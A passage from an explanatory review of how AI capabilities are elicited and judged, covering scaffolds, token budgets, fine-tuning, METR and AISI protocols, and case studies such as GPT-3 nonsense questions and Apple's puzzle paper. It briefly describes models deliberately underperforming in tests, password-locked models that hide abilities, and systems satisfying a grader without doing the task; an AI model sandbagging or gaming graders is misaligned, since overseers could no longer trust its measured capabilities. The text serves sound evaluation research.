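The 28 points reflect more than the scaffold's design. ReAct, the outlier for Opus 4.7, was also the only scaffold with different tools. It had a web browser, while the others had a search tool and a text editor. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning to save money, and a planning scaffold may help more when a model can't plan privately before it acts. But tools can't explain everything, since the small Claude Haiku 4.5 did clearly better on the easier questions with the plan-first scaffold than with the three-role one, which had the same tools.

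Commercial scaffolds might be expected to do better still, since companies have spent far more effort on them. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with two products for programmers. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with the same model in Triframe, METR's own scaffold, which proposes and rates several actions at each step.

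Neither product was clearly better than the scaffold METR compared it with. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR read the runs in which the products did unusually badly and corrected some that the grading program had failed for a stray space or line break. One reason for the result may be that companies design these products for use with a person. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering to do more, although there was no user to respond.

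These results are compatible if most of a scaffold's benefit comes from a few essential abilities. An agent that can't run code or keep track of a long task will gain a lot from a scaffold that lets it do so. Once it has these abilities, refining the scaffold further may add little, at least for software tasks. But Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed a public leaderboard of agents, think the scaffold can sometimes matter nearly as much as the model.

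### Computing time and repeated attempts

Models use tokens to plan, act, check their work and start again. Every test sets a token limit, and an agent that reaches it fails, even if it was about to succeed. Testers can raise the limit, let the model submit several answers, or run several copies in parallel. When a run becomes too long for the model to process at once, the scaffold can replace the earlier part with a summary.

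Even without tools, extra tokens help on some questions. When Ku turned off reasoning in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, accuracy on the law school test fell by up to eight points, several times the effect of changing the prompt.

The largest study of computing budgets is the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with limits between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt. On five of the benchmarks, models could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition they received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other they received only confirmation that the system had saved it.

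Larger token budgets improved results on tests of hacking, mathematics, expert knowledge and command-line work. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program.

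McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submission improved results on all five benchmarks where they studied it. Telling the model whether it was right helped most on expert-knowledge questions and on repairs to real software. This feedback makes the test much easier, as it would for a student who could hand in 999 answers and stop at the first correct one. Scores obtained this way are a fair guide only for users who can recognise a correct answer themselves.

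Hacking tasks show the clearest gains from longer runs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a model's success rate rose from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, it would gain about 5.4 points per doubling, so the next five points would take nearly another 50 million tokens.

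Ordinary users can afford these budgets. A run with a 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing becomes expensive because testers run many tasks many times.

A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Budgets therefore strongly affect time horizons. For hacking tasks, AISI uses a stricter time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models, this horizon rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours.

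Other work has found less benefit. When METR raised Claude Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, the model's time horizon barely changed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance eventually levels off for models from every period it examined. It also estimates that a model needs about 25 times as much computing when it runs to match one trained with ten times as much computing. On some tasks, extra tokens cannot make up for using a weaker model.

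### Further training

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Testers can train the model to imitate demonstrations of good work, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks itself and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. Fine-tuning may teach the model something new, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the model already had the ability.

One way around this problem is to hide an ability on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Training on a small number of good demonstrations was often enough, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow part of the subject. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably.

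A few demonstrations would rarely teach a model a difficult skill from scratch, so these results support treating fine-tuning as a way to reveal abilities it already has. Reinforcement learning only works for this if the model sometimes produces a good answer, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. But the locks were artificial, and an ability that a model fails to show for ordinary reasons may be easier or harder to recover.

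### Knowledge that sampling does not reveal

Models may also hold information that their answers don't contain, even though nobody has deliberately hidden it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such knowledge in three small open models from Meta, Google and Mistral. They asked roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book or who someone married, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. If the correct answer never appeared, they added it to the sampled answers.

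They then measured how well different methods ranked the answers. A method's score on a question is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which it ranks the correct one higher. For example, if a list contains one correct answer and four incorrect ones, a method that ranks the correct answer above three of the incorrect ones scores 75%.

Gekhman and colleagues measured external knowledge using only what an outsider can observe, such as the probability that the model would write an answer, or would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. To measure internal knowledge, they trained a simple classifier to judge answers from the model's internal activity. They trained it on other questions, so it couldn't have learned the answers to the test questions.

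Internal knowledge was greater in all three models, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama. These percentages are relative differences in ranking scores, not in the number of facts a model knows. For example, a model has a gap of 40% if its probabilities rank 50% of the pairs correctly and its internal activity ranks 70% correctly.

On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A thousand failures are good evidence that the model will rarely answer correctly when asked that way, but much weaker evidence that it lacks the information. A better method of choosing among the samples would not help on these questions, because none of the samples is correct.

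Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording of each question, and some of the missing answers might have appeared with another. Ranking is also easier than recall. Many people who can't remember an author's name would pick it out of a list, and it is debatable whether they know it. An answer the model never gives is no use to someone who can only ask it questions, but someone with the weights could use the model's internal activity, as Gekhman and colleagues did. They improved accuracy by a relative 12% by choosing the sampled answer that their classifier ranked highest. They calculate that a further 40% would have been possible if the missing answers had been among the samples.

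### How METR and AISI search for a model's best performance

METR has published guidelines for estimating what a model could do with a moderate amount of further improvement. They use one set of tasks for development and a separate set for the final test. The evaluators proceed as follows:

1. They give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with the best scaffold they have. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, they use the one that performs best.
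2. They run the development tasks, read the failures and sort them into three groups. A "spurious" failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions. A "real" failure, such as misunderstanding a technical concept, has no obvious fix. A "tradeoff" has a fix that could cause trouble elsewhere. For example, an agent may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could make it careless on other tasks.
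3. They improve the training and scaffold, and repeat the process. They must deal with every spurious failure, and can stop once they have addressed all the major types of failure, or the five most important if new types keep appearing.
4. They run the test tasks. They repair any remaining spurious failures and rerun those tasks, or count them as successes, but let real failures stand.
5. They look for warning signs. Poor results on easy tasks suggest bad elicitation, and much better results on the development tasks than on the test suggest that the improvements suit only the tasks used to develop them.
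6. They check the whole procedure on a familiar model to see whether it gives a sensible score.
7. They write a report that explains each failure, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

Counting a spurious failure as a success can overstate a model's ability, because a model that refused a task might have failed it anyway. Overstatement is acceptable when the aim is to avoid underestimating a danger, but the score would be a poor basis for comparing products. METR describes the advice in its guidelines as informed guesswork, and it had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it wrote them.

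The AI Security Institute's protocol makes elicitation more like a scientific experiment. Researchers first choose a baseline for comparison, decide how they will analyse the results and run a small pilot study. They make sure no test answers have leaked into the development material. Then they fix glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly and work through the known prompting techniques. They may also generate several answers and pick the best, or have copies of the model criticise each other. Finally, they report both what worked and what didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat the failed attempts.

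AISI has since added computing budgets to its tests. It runs models at several budgets and checks whether they keep solving harder tasks as the budget rises. If they do, the score is only a lower bound. To avoid paying for tokens that achieve nothing, AISI and the security company Irregular also calculate the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed when each costs $1, 30% when each costs $10 and 35% when each costs $50. The costs per success are $100, $33 and $143, so the $10 budget is the most economical, but an evaluator trying to find the most the model can do would still need the $50 budget.

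### When an evaluator can conclude that an ability is absent

Barnett and Thiergart argue that testing can never set an upper bound on what a model can do, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit. This is hard to dispute if the bound has to cover everything that anyone might ever achieve with the model.

Most decisions need only a narrower claim, such as that a small criminal group couldn't get this model to write working malware with the methods now available. Barnett and Thiergart accept that sufficiently skilled testers could in principle establish this, but doubt that current tests are good enough. METR's and AISI's procedures suggest what the evidence should look like:

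- The model succeeds at easier tasks of the same kind in the same setup, so the tools and the grading work.
- Its results have stopped improving as testers add tokens, attempts and better prompts.
- Someone has read the failed runs and found no refusals, bugs or other faults with an easy fix.
- Fine-tuning on similar tasks doesn't produce the ability.
- Another team, with at least the resources of the people the claim is about, has tried to do better and failed.

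Each condition is weak evidence on its own. Results that level off may reflect a poor scaffold, and an agent that handles easy tasks may still lack a tool that the hard ones require. Together, the conditions make it unlikely that evaluators have missed an easy improvement. Evaluators should also date their conclusion and repeat the tests when better methods appear. METR recommends checking later whether other teams have beaten the original score, which over time would show how often evaluators wrongly conclude that a model can't do something.

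Fine-tuning is the most demanding of these tests, and some evaluators hope to use it as an upper bound on capability. They reason that if a model still does a task badly after training that rewards doing it well, it probably can't do better, though this depends on several assumptions.

The training tasks must resemble the test closely enough that whatever holds the model back in the test also appears in training, where it can be corrected. The demonstrations must be at least as good as the model's own best work. Training a model to copy a mediocre human programmer may make it worse if it already had a better method. With reinforcement learning, the graders must be able to recognise a better answer. Training also requires enough examples and, for reinforcement learning, some early successes.

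These assumptions are most plausible for familiar tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as exploiting a known type of software flaw. They fail where a model might surpass the people who provide its training examples. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can train a model on examples of security flaws that people haven't discovered. Models can also deliberately underperform in tests, which is another reason not to base a safety decision on low scores alone.

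In practice, evaluators also use evidence besides test results. When METR concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed a low risk of certain catastrophes, it relied on its own test results, the model's written reasoning and what OpenAI said about the model's training and expected abilities. A developer's statements are hard for outsiders to check, but the developer may know of a promising method that the testers haven't tried.

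### Whether the gap has narrowed

There is a good argument that the elicitation gap should shrink as training improves. Users once had to tell a model to work step by step, but developers now train models to do so unprompted. Training also teaches models to use tools and recover from mistakes, which scaffolds used to handle. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to find easy improvements before outsiders do.

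The evidence on prompt wording fits this argument. One model's scores in 2024 differed by 45 points between prompts, compared with 1.5 points or less for the models in Ku's study. However, the tests and prompts were different, and part of the older sensitivity may have come from grading. METR also gained nothing from specialised scaffolds, which fits the argument too.

Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but among Anthropic's models, the most capable gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions. This may partly reflect how difficult the tasks were. No scaffold can do much for a model that already succeeds at nearly everything or has no chance, so scaffolds should make the most difference on tasks that a model can only just manage. As models improve, the tasks they can only just manage become harder, so a difference that has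 disappeared on an old benchmark may reappear on a new one.

The gap between results with small and large computing budgets has widened. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive models from the same companies, using the same tasks and scaffold, and found that the newer ones usually made better use of large budgets. AISI estimates that progress on hacking tasks over the past year looks about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of individual tasks, but a tester who kept the old token limit would have missed a growing share of what the models could do.

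This evidence suggests that the gap between typical and best-case results has narrowed for short questions and widened for long tasks. On a law exam, a careful expert will get little more from a leading model than someone who pastes in the question. On a task that would take a person a day, the result may depend on whether the user spends $1 or $50 on computing.

Published research can understate AI capability simply because many papers test old models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examined thousands of evaluations published since 2022 and compared the models they tested with the best one available at the time of testing. The median paper tested a model about 10 points behind the best on Epoch AI's capability index, and the lag was growing by about four points a year. Fewer than one in five of the papers available in full gave the date of their tests. Among papers that did, the median lag was only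 3.5 points, so some of the larger figure may come from guessing the dates of the rest.

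## When a failure shows that an ability is missing

A wrong answer has six common explanations. The system may lack the ability, or it may have failed because of an auxiliary demand, which is something the test requires besides the ability it is supposed to measure. The question or the grading may be faulty. The run may have been unlucky, or the model may have refused. The model may also be outdated, in which case the failure can be genuine even though current systems no longer fail that way. Testers can tell these explanations apart by changing one thing and trying again.

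| Explanation | What the tester should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Missing ability | The model keeps failing across wordings, attempts and larger budgets, but does easier tasks in the same format |
| Auxiliary demand | The model succeeds once the tester removes the demand and leaves the rest of the task alone |
| Faulty question or grader | Experts disagree about the answer, or the grader rejects a correct answer that an expert wrote |
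| Unlucky sample | Most repeats of the identical prompt succeed |
| Refusal | The model declines or avoids the question, but does a harmless task that needs the same skill |
| Outdated model | A current model succeeds on the original question and on new ones of the same kind |

Reading the response and checking the answer key take little time, so they should come first. Repeating the prompt is also quick. A model that succeeds 90% of the time will fail one attempt in ten, but it will fail all five attempts in only one of every 100,000 sets of five. Bad luck is therefore unlikely to explain five straight failures by such a model. An auxiliary demand still could, because it would affect every run. If a newer model succeeds, the claim that AI can't do the task is false, but the older model may still have lacked the ability.

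Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, set out the reasoning behind most arguments from failure. If a model has an ability, it should succeed at every task for which that ability is enough. When it fails at one of these tasks, people should be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability no longer best explains its successes elsewhere. The weak point is the assumption that the ability alone is enough, since nearly every test also requires a model to understand the instructions, keep track of the material and answer in a certain form. Grzankowski and colleagues accept the inference only when no other explanation of the failure is equally good.

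### Fair tests for people and machines

Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but this doesn't show that they know nothing about gravity, because they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses this example to argue that AI researchers should take the same care. A comparison is fair only if the result doesn't depend on limits unrelated to the ability in question.

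Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be because their vocal tracts are the wrong shape. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, and the shape of his vocal tract couldn't explain that.

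Firestone describes three ways to make a comparison fair: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or give each a version of the task that suits it. The second method explained a mistake by image classifiers, which confidently labelled some patterns of visual noise as everyday objects such as a crossword puzzle. The classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a person could say "black and white stripes". When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from such labels too, the people agreed with the classifiers more often than chance.

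One failure held up under this kind of scrutiny. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned almost nothing from a million. Missing labels couldn't explain the failure, because the only answers required were "same" and "different". The test wasn't specially suited to people either, since ducklings and insects can do similar tasks.

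Firestone took this as good evidence of a deep difference between people and these particular networks, in which signals travel only forwards from the image to the answer. It was weaker evidence about all networks of that design. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) argued in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that feedback connections might not be necessary for visual reasoning after all.

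In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026) accuse language model researchers of a double standard. Psychologists who study people infer ability from success and inability from failure, and check both inferences. Millière and Rathkopf argue that language model researchers readily infer inability from failure but seldom infer ability from success. They suspect this comes from a reasonable wish not to treat models as people, but they call it a bias to infer inability without checking for other causes of the failure.

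They describe three such causes. The first is an auxiliary demand. A tester who wants to know whether a model is sensitive to English grammar can ask it whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or can check which one the model gives the higher probability. The second method often produces better results because it doesn't require the model to make explicit judgements about grammar.

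The second cause is too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf ran an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in mason jars but needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions, the model ranked "jars" as the more likely thing to be too big. After more repetitions, it ranked the correct answer, "glow sticks", higher.

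The third is interference inside the model. A small network trained on a type of addition can learn a general method and still give wrong answers for a while, because answers it memorised earlier interfere with that method.

People and models also often get different amounts of help. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses, like the one about the mouse, the cat and the dog, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen. The examples may have taught the models the task, just as practice may have taught the people, so a fair comparison has to give such help to both or to neither.

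People and models can also be scored by different standards. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against dismissing people's mistakes as slips while expecting models to be almost perfect. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes as scoring other systems against an inflated idea of human competence. Researchers can correct for it by excusing the same kinds of error in people and models, or by giving people the same test and counting all their errors.

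### Nonsense questions for GPT-3

In 2020 Kevin Lacker tested GPT-3 for *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. His prompt began with five ordinary factual questions and their answers, a format OpenAI suggested. GPT-3 then answered many common-sense questions correctly, but it also answered nonsense questions as if they made sense, replying that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. It answered that it understood these questions when Lacker asked.

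GPT-3 may have been unable to tell sense from nonsense, or the prompt may have misled it. GPT-3 continues a text in a likely way, and every question in Lacker's prompt received a straight answer. Lacker warned that a different prompt could drastically change the behaviour. People also answer faulty questions. Grzankowski and colleagues cite the Moses illusion, in which people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark reply "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's.

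Nick Cammarata of OpenAI rewrote the prompt to say that the AI answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and added two examples of nonsense. This worked, but Cammarata had tried only a few questions. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a larger test with more examples in the prompt. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions. Its handling of sensible questions matters just as much, because a program that rejected everything would have caught all 15. GPT-3 accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions. Five of the seven it rejected were questions it had no way of answering, such as one asking for Larry Page's email password.

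That tally slightly overstates GPT-3's performance. GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because both examples in the prompt that began with "How" were nonsense. The tester added two sensible "How" questions to the prompt, tried again and counted a success. The tally also leaves out eight sensible questions that the tester wrote to resemble the nonsense examples. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" and "Where do people learn to play piano?"

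Those six mistakes suggest that GPT-3 was partly matching words with the examples in the prompt. But that can't easily explain why it rejected a question about how many eyes a foot has and accepted the same question about a spider, since neither question resembled an example.

The argument resumed in June 2022, when *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* defended GPT-3 with a similar prompt. Davis (2022), who had criticised GPT-3 with Marcus, suspected that this prompt led GPT-3 to separate ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. To test this, he wrote unusual questions that made sense. He also allowed a third answer, "I don't know", because people might say "yo be real" to a question they merely found odd.

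GPT-3 made new errors. It dismissed as nonsense questions about whether there are as many muses as planets and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. Of the seven questions it answered, it got five right and two wrong. Davis had changed the prompt, but when he tried some of the questions with the original prompt, GPT-3 still dismissed the same ones and gave wrong answers where it had said "I don't know".

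Davis concluded that GPT-3 was probably doing better than chance but was unreliable, and noted that the sample was very small. The earlier test is consistent with this conclusion, since Lacker's questions had not shown that GPT-3 was unable to recognise nonsense and Cammarata's prompt had not shown that it could do so dependably. The prompt mostly made GPT-3 more willing to reject questions, so it answered fewer nonsensical ones but rejected more sensible ones.

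### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", often giving two instead of three. Grzankowski and colleagues attribute the mistake to the way models receive text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which for this word might be "str", "aw" and "berry". The model then receives a code for each token rather than its letters. Similarly, a person who hears the word spoken can count the r's only by knowing how to spell it. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore compare the mistake to a limit of perception, and think it reveals little about reasoning.

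Tokens are probably only part of the explanation. Models learn a lot about spelling from their training text, and one that can spell out "strawberry" has all the information it needs. Counting is a separate difficulty, and Millière and Rathkopf note that language models can't do it reliably without a tool such as a program. In Lacker's interview, for example, GPT-3 wrote a correct line of code for counting the X's in a list, but when he gave it a list of eight numbers and no X's, it counted two.

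A tester can separate the two difficulties by writing the word with spaces between the letters, so that each letter usually becomes its own token. The model should then count correctly if tokens are the problem, but if counting is the problem, it should still fail and should also miscount whole words in a list. Asking the model to spell the word before counting tests whether it knows the letters. Letting it run a one-line program removes both difficulties, but then a correct answer shows only that the model knows which program to write.

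What a failure shows about a model depends on the claim being made. A model that miscounts letters in ordinary text can't be trusted to check a crossword, whatever the cause. Someone who cites the mistake as proof that the model can't reason needs to show that it also fails when it can see the letters and has only a few things to count.

### Apple's puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 the Apple researchers Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The same method works for any number of disks, but n disks take 2^n − 1 moves, so five take 31 and ten take 1,023. The other puzzles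 involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and taking pairs of people across a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models had a fundamental limit.

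Alex Lawsen soon published a reply, with Anthropic's Claude Opus listed as co-author. It argued that the models had run out of room to write every move, and that they could produce a short program to solve a 15-disk tower. It also pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, yet the researchers had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but its objection about the river puzzle is correct.

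Neither objection explains all the failures. The models had a limit of 64,000 tokens. If each move takes about ten tokens, a 13-disk solution would need about 82,000 and couldn't fit. But a ten-disk solution would need only about 10,000, and accuracy was already close to zero at that size. In the river puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

Occasional slips could explain part of the collapse, because the grader requires every move to be right and longer solutions have more chances to go wrong. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would solve the puzzle 97% of the time with five disks, 77% with eight, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve. Its accuracy would collapse even though its ability had not changed. If this were the cause, each move would be equally likely to go wrong however many disks there were. Slips at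 this rate can't explain the failure with three pairs, or why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew.

Later in 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of long answers, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. The models also solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs, as long as the puzzles had solutions. These puzzles are easier than they sound because, if the boat holds four people, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this works for any number of pairs.

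The original paper's results therefore reflected both invalid questions and a real weakness in carrying out long procedures by hand. The weakness matters less for a system that can run code, because a few lines of code can list the moves for any number of disks. It could still matter in long tasks that no short program can do.

### Controlled variants of one problem

Critics can make a stronger argument by designing the test so that the usual excuses for failure predict different results. For example, they can write several versions of a problem that share the same logic, as in Harding and Sharadin's test with reworded sums. A pattern in the model's mistakes can then show what it is responding to instead of the logic.

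Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with a simple task. The model reads a list of statements in random order, such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and "Bob is in front of Cal", and has to say whether the person at one end of the line is in front of the person at the other. A second version of each problem has the same answer but reverses the wording of some statements, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy". The lines had between 4 and 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of problems at each length. Jiang and Zhai tested six GPT and Qwen models with their reasoning switched off or set to the minimum.

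GPT-4.1 did well on short lines and much worse on long ones.

| GPT-4.1 | 4 people | 1,024 people |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 98.3% | 73.1% |
| Both versions right | 97.0% | 56.8% |
| Only one version right | 2.5% | 32.7% |
| Both versions wrong | 0.5% | 10.5% |

An average can hide this inconsistency. GPT-5-mini got only one version right in about a third of the pairs. It still scored 70% on the original versions and 72% on the rewritten ones, because in those pairs it missed the original about as often as the rewrite.

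Since the models' answers vary by chance, some of these disagreements would have occurred even if the wording hadn't changed. Jiang and Zhai therefore included a control that only shuffled the statements. Rewriting the statements as well lowered the agreement between versions by a further 12.4 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 9.7 for GPT-5. Chance would affect both comparisons, so it can't explain the further drop.

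The choice of words mattered too. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of these questions, although "yes" was correct for only half. Running out of capacity would not obviously explain why the model favored "yes", or why it did so mainly with one pair of words.

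Jiang and Zhai also trained a small Qwen model to imitate correct answers about other relations until it got all of those questions right. Its accuracy on "in front of" barely moved from 56%, and guessing would score 50%. The model had learned to handle the words in its training examples without learning a rule it could apply to new words. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 81%, though the model still did poorly on the longest lines.

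These results are good evidence that the models didn't apply one ordering rule consistently under these conditions. They don't show that the models can't reason through a long chain, because the question has a shortcut, as Jiang and Zhai acknowledge. The person at the front appears in only one statement, which places them ahead of somebody, so a model can answer by finding that statement, without working through the rest of the line. A failure on a long line could therefore come from trouble finding the right statement among a thousand.

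A system can also make consistent errors because it misuses knowledge it has. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a traveller who reliably gets lost because he holds an accurate map the wrong way round. Similarly, on short lines, Jiang and Zhai could read the correct answer from the small Qwen model's internal activity even when a bias made it write the wrong one. The internal signal was weaker on longer, rewritten problems, so the model seemed to have lost some of the information there. Millière and Rathkopf recommend using this kind of evidence to decide whether a model lacks an ability or something else is suppressing it.

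More reasoning removed most of the failures. GPT-5.4, a later model, averaged 77.1% on the original versions without reasoning and 99.9% with high reasoning effort, and its two answers then agreed 99.4% of the time, so too little computation was a large part of the problem for that model. But in a separate test with 2,048 people, it scored 94% on the original versions and 65% on the rewritten ones, even though none of its answers were cut short. That test also changed how the problems were presented, so length may not be the cause.

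The study also shows how to report results under an output limit, which caused confusion in the debate over Apple's puzzles. Among the problems it finished, a larger Qwen model with reasoning switched on and a limit of 24,000 tokens was right on 100% of the original versions and 99.6% of the rewritten ones. Counting unfinished answers as wrong reduced these figures to 87.0% and 79.1%. The first pair is better evidence of whether the model can solve problems it has room to finish, and the second pair is better evidence of what a user with that limit would get.

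### When every failure has an excuse

Someone who is free to choose an explanation after each failure can defend any claim that a model has an ability. If a better prompt doesn't help, they can say the model needed more tokens, and if more tokens don't help, they can say the question was unnatural. Some excuses are hard to check even in principle. Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that a model whose good method is repeatedly disrupted by interference has a fragile ability. They reply that researchers can sometimes isolate the part of the network that carries out the good method. Without such evidence, attributing a failure to interference doesn't explain it.

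A dispute about analogies shows how to test an excuse for a model's failure. Language models did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that they did worse when the alphabet was scrambled. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly. If Webb and colleagues are right, the models should recover when they can use a program to count, and they should fail at counting positions even when the question involves no analogy. If the models could count the positions correctly and still got the analogies wrong, poor counting would not explain the failure.

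Before seeing new results, someone who defends an ability after a failure should therefore state:

- what the obstacle is, and which other tasks the model should fail because of it;
- what change would remove the obstacle without giving away the answer;
- how well the model should then do on new questions, and how many prompts or settings the defender may try first;
- what result would persuade the defender that the ability is missing.

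Critics should also say in advance which versions of a problem a system with the ability would pass, so that they can't move to a harder version each time it succeeds.

The three disputes look different by this standard. A defender of GPT-3 who blamed Lacker's prompt should have expected a better prompt to catch nonsense without rejecting sensible questions. With a new prompt, GPT-3 caught the nonsense but also rejected six of the eight sensible questions that resembled the examples. Someone who blames tokens for the "strawberry" mistake should expect spacing out the letters to fix it, which anyone can check in a minute on any model. Those who blamed the Tower of Hanoi failures on the length of the answers should have expected models to solve puzzles with well over eight disks when they could work a few moves at a time, but the models tested by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did not.

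## When a success shows that an ability is present

A system can get a right answer without having the ability that people credit it with. It may have guessed, or met the answer in its training text or online. It may have satisfied the grading program without doing the task. A person may have supplied the hardest step, or the system may have failed hundreds of times before the one success that somebody announced. Each possibility calls for a different check:

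- To rule out a guess, testers can ask more questions of the same kind and compare the score with what guessing would earn, or demand the working as well as the answer.
- To rule out a remembered or borrowed answer, they can search the literature and use problems whose solutions nobody has published.
- To rule out an exploited grader, they can read the answer themselves and pass it to a second checker that the system can't alter.
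- To measure human guidance, they can publish every prompt and run the task again with nothing but the original question.
- To allow for hidden failures, they need the number of problems and attempts, preferably from a list that someone fixed in advance.

A success that fails these checks may still be evidence of a different ability. A model that finds the answer in a forgotten paper can search the literature, which is useful in itself. A success is still real when failures go unreported, but readers can't tell whether the model succeeds every time or once in a thousand attempts.

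### Guessable answers and full proofs

Guessing can produce a high score when many attempts are allowed. A program with no ability in a subject that picks at random among four options has a 25% chance of being right on one attempt, but its pass@10, the chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, is 94%. Having more possible answers makes a lucky guess less likely, but with enough attempts even UNIFORM, the program that picks tokens at random, would get any sum right.

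A proof is much harder to produce by luck, because it may need hundreds of steps, each following from those before it. Extra attempts still raise the score, but every extra success is a valid proof that the system wrote. On proofs, pass@k measures what a system can find in k attempts.

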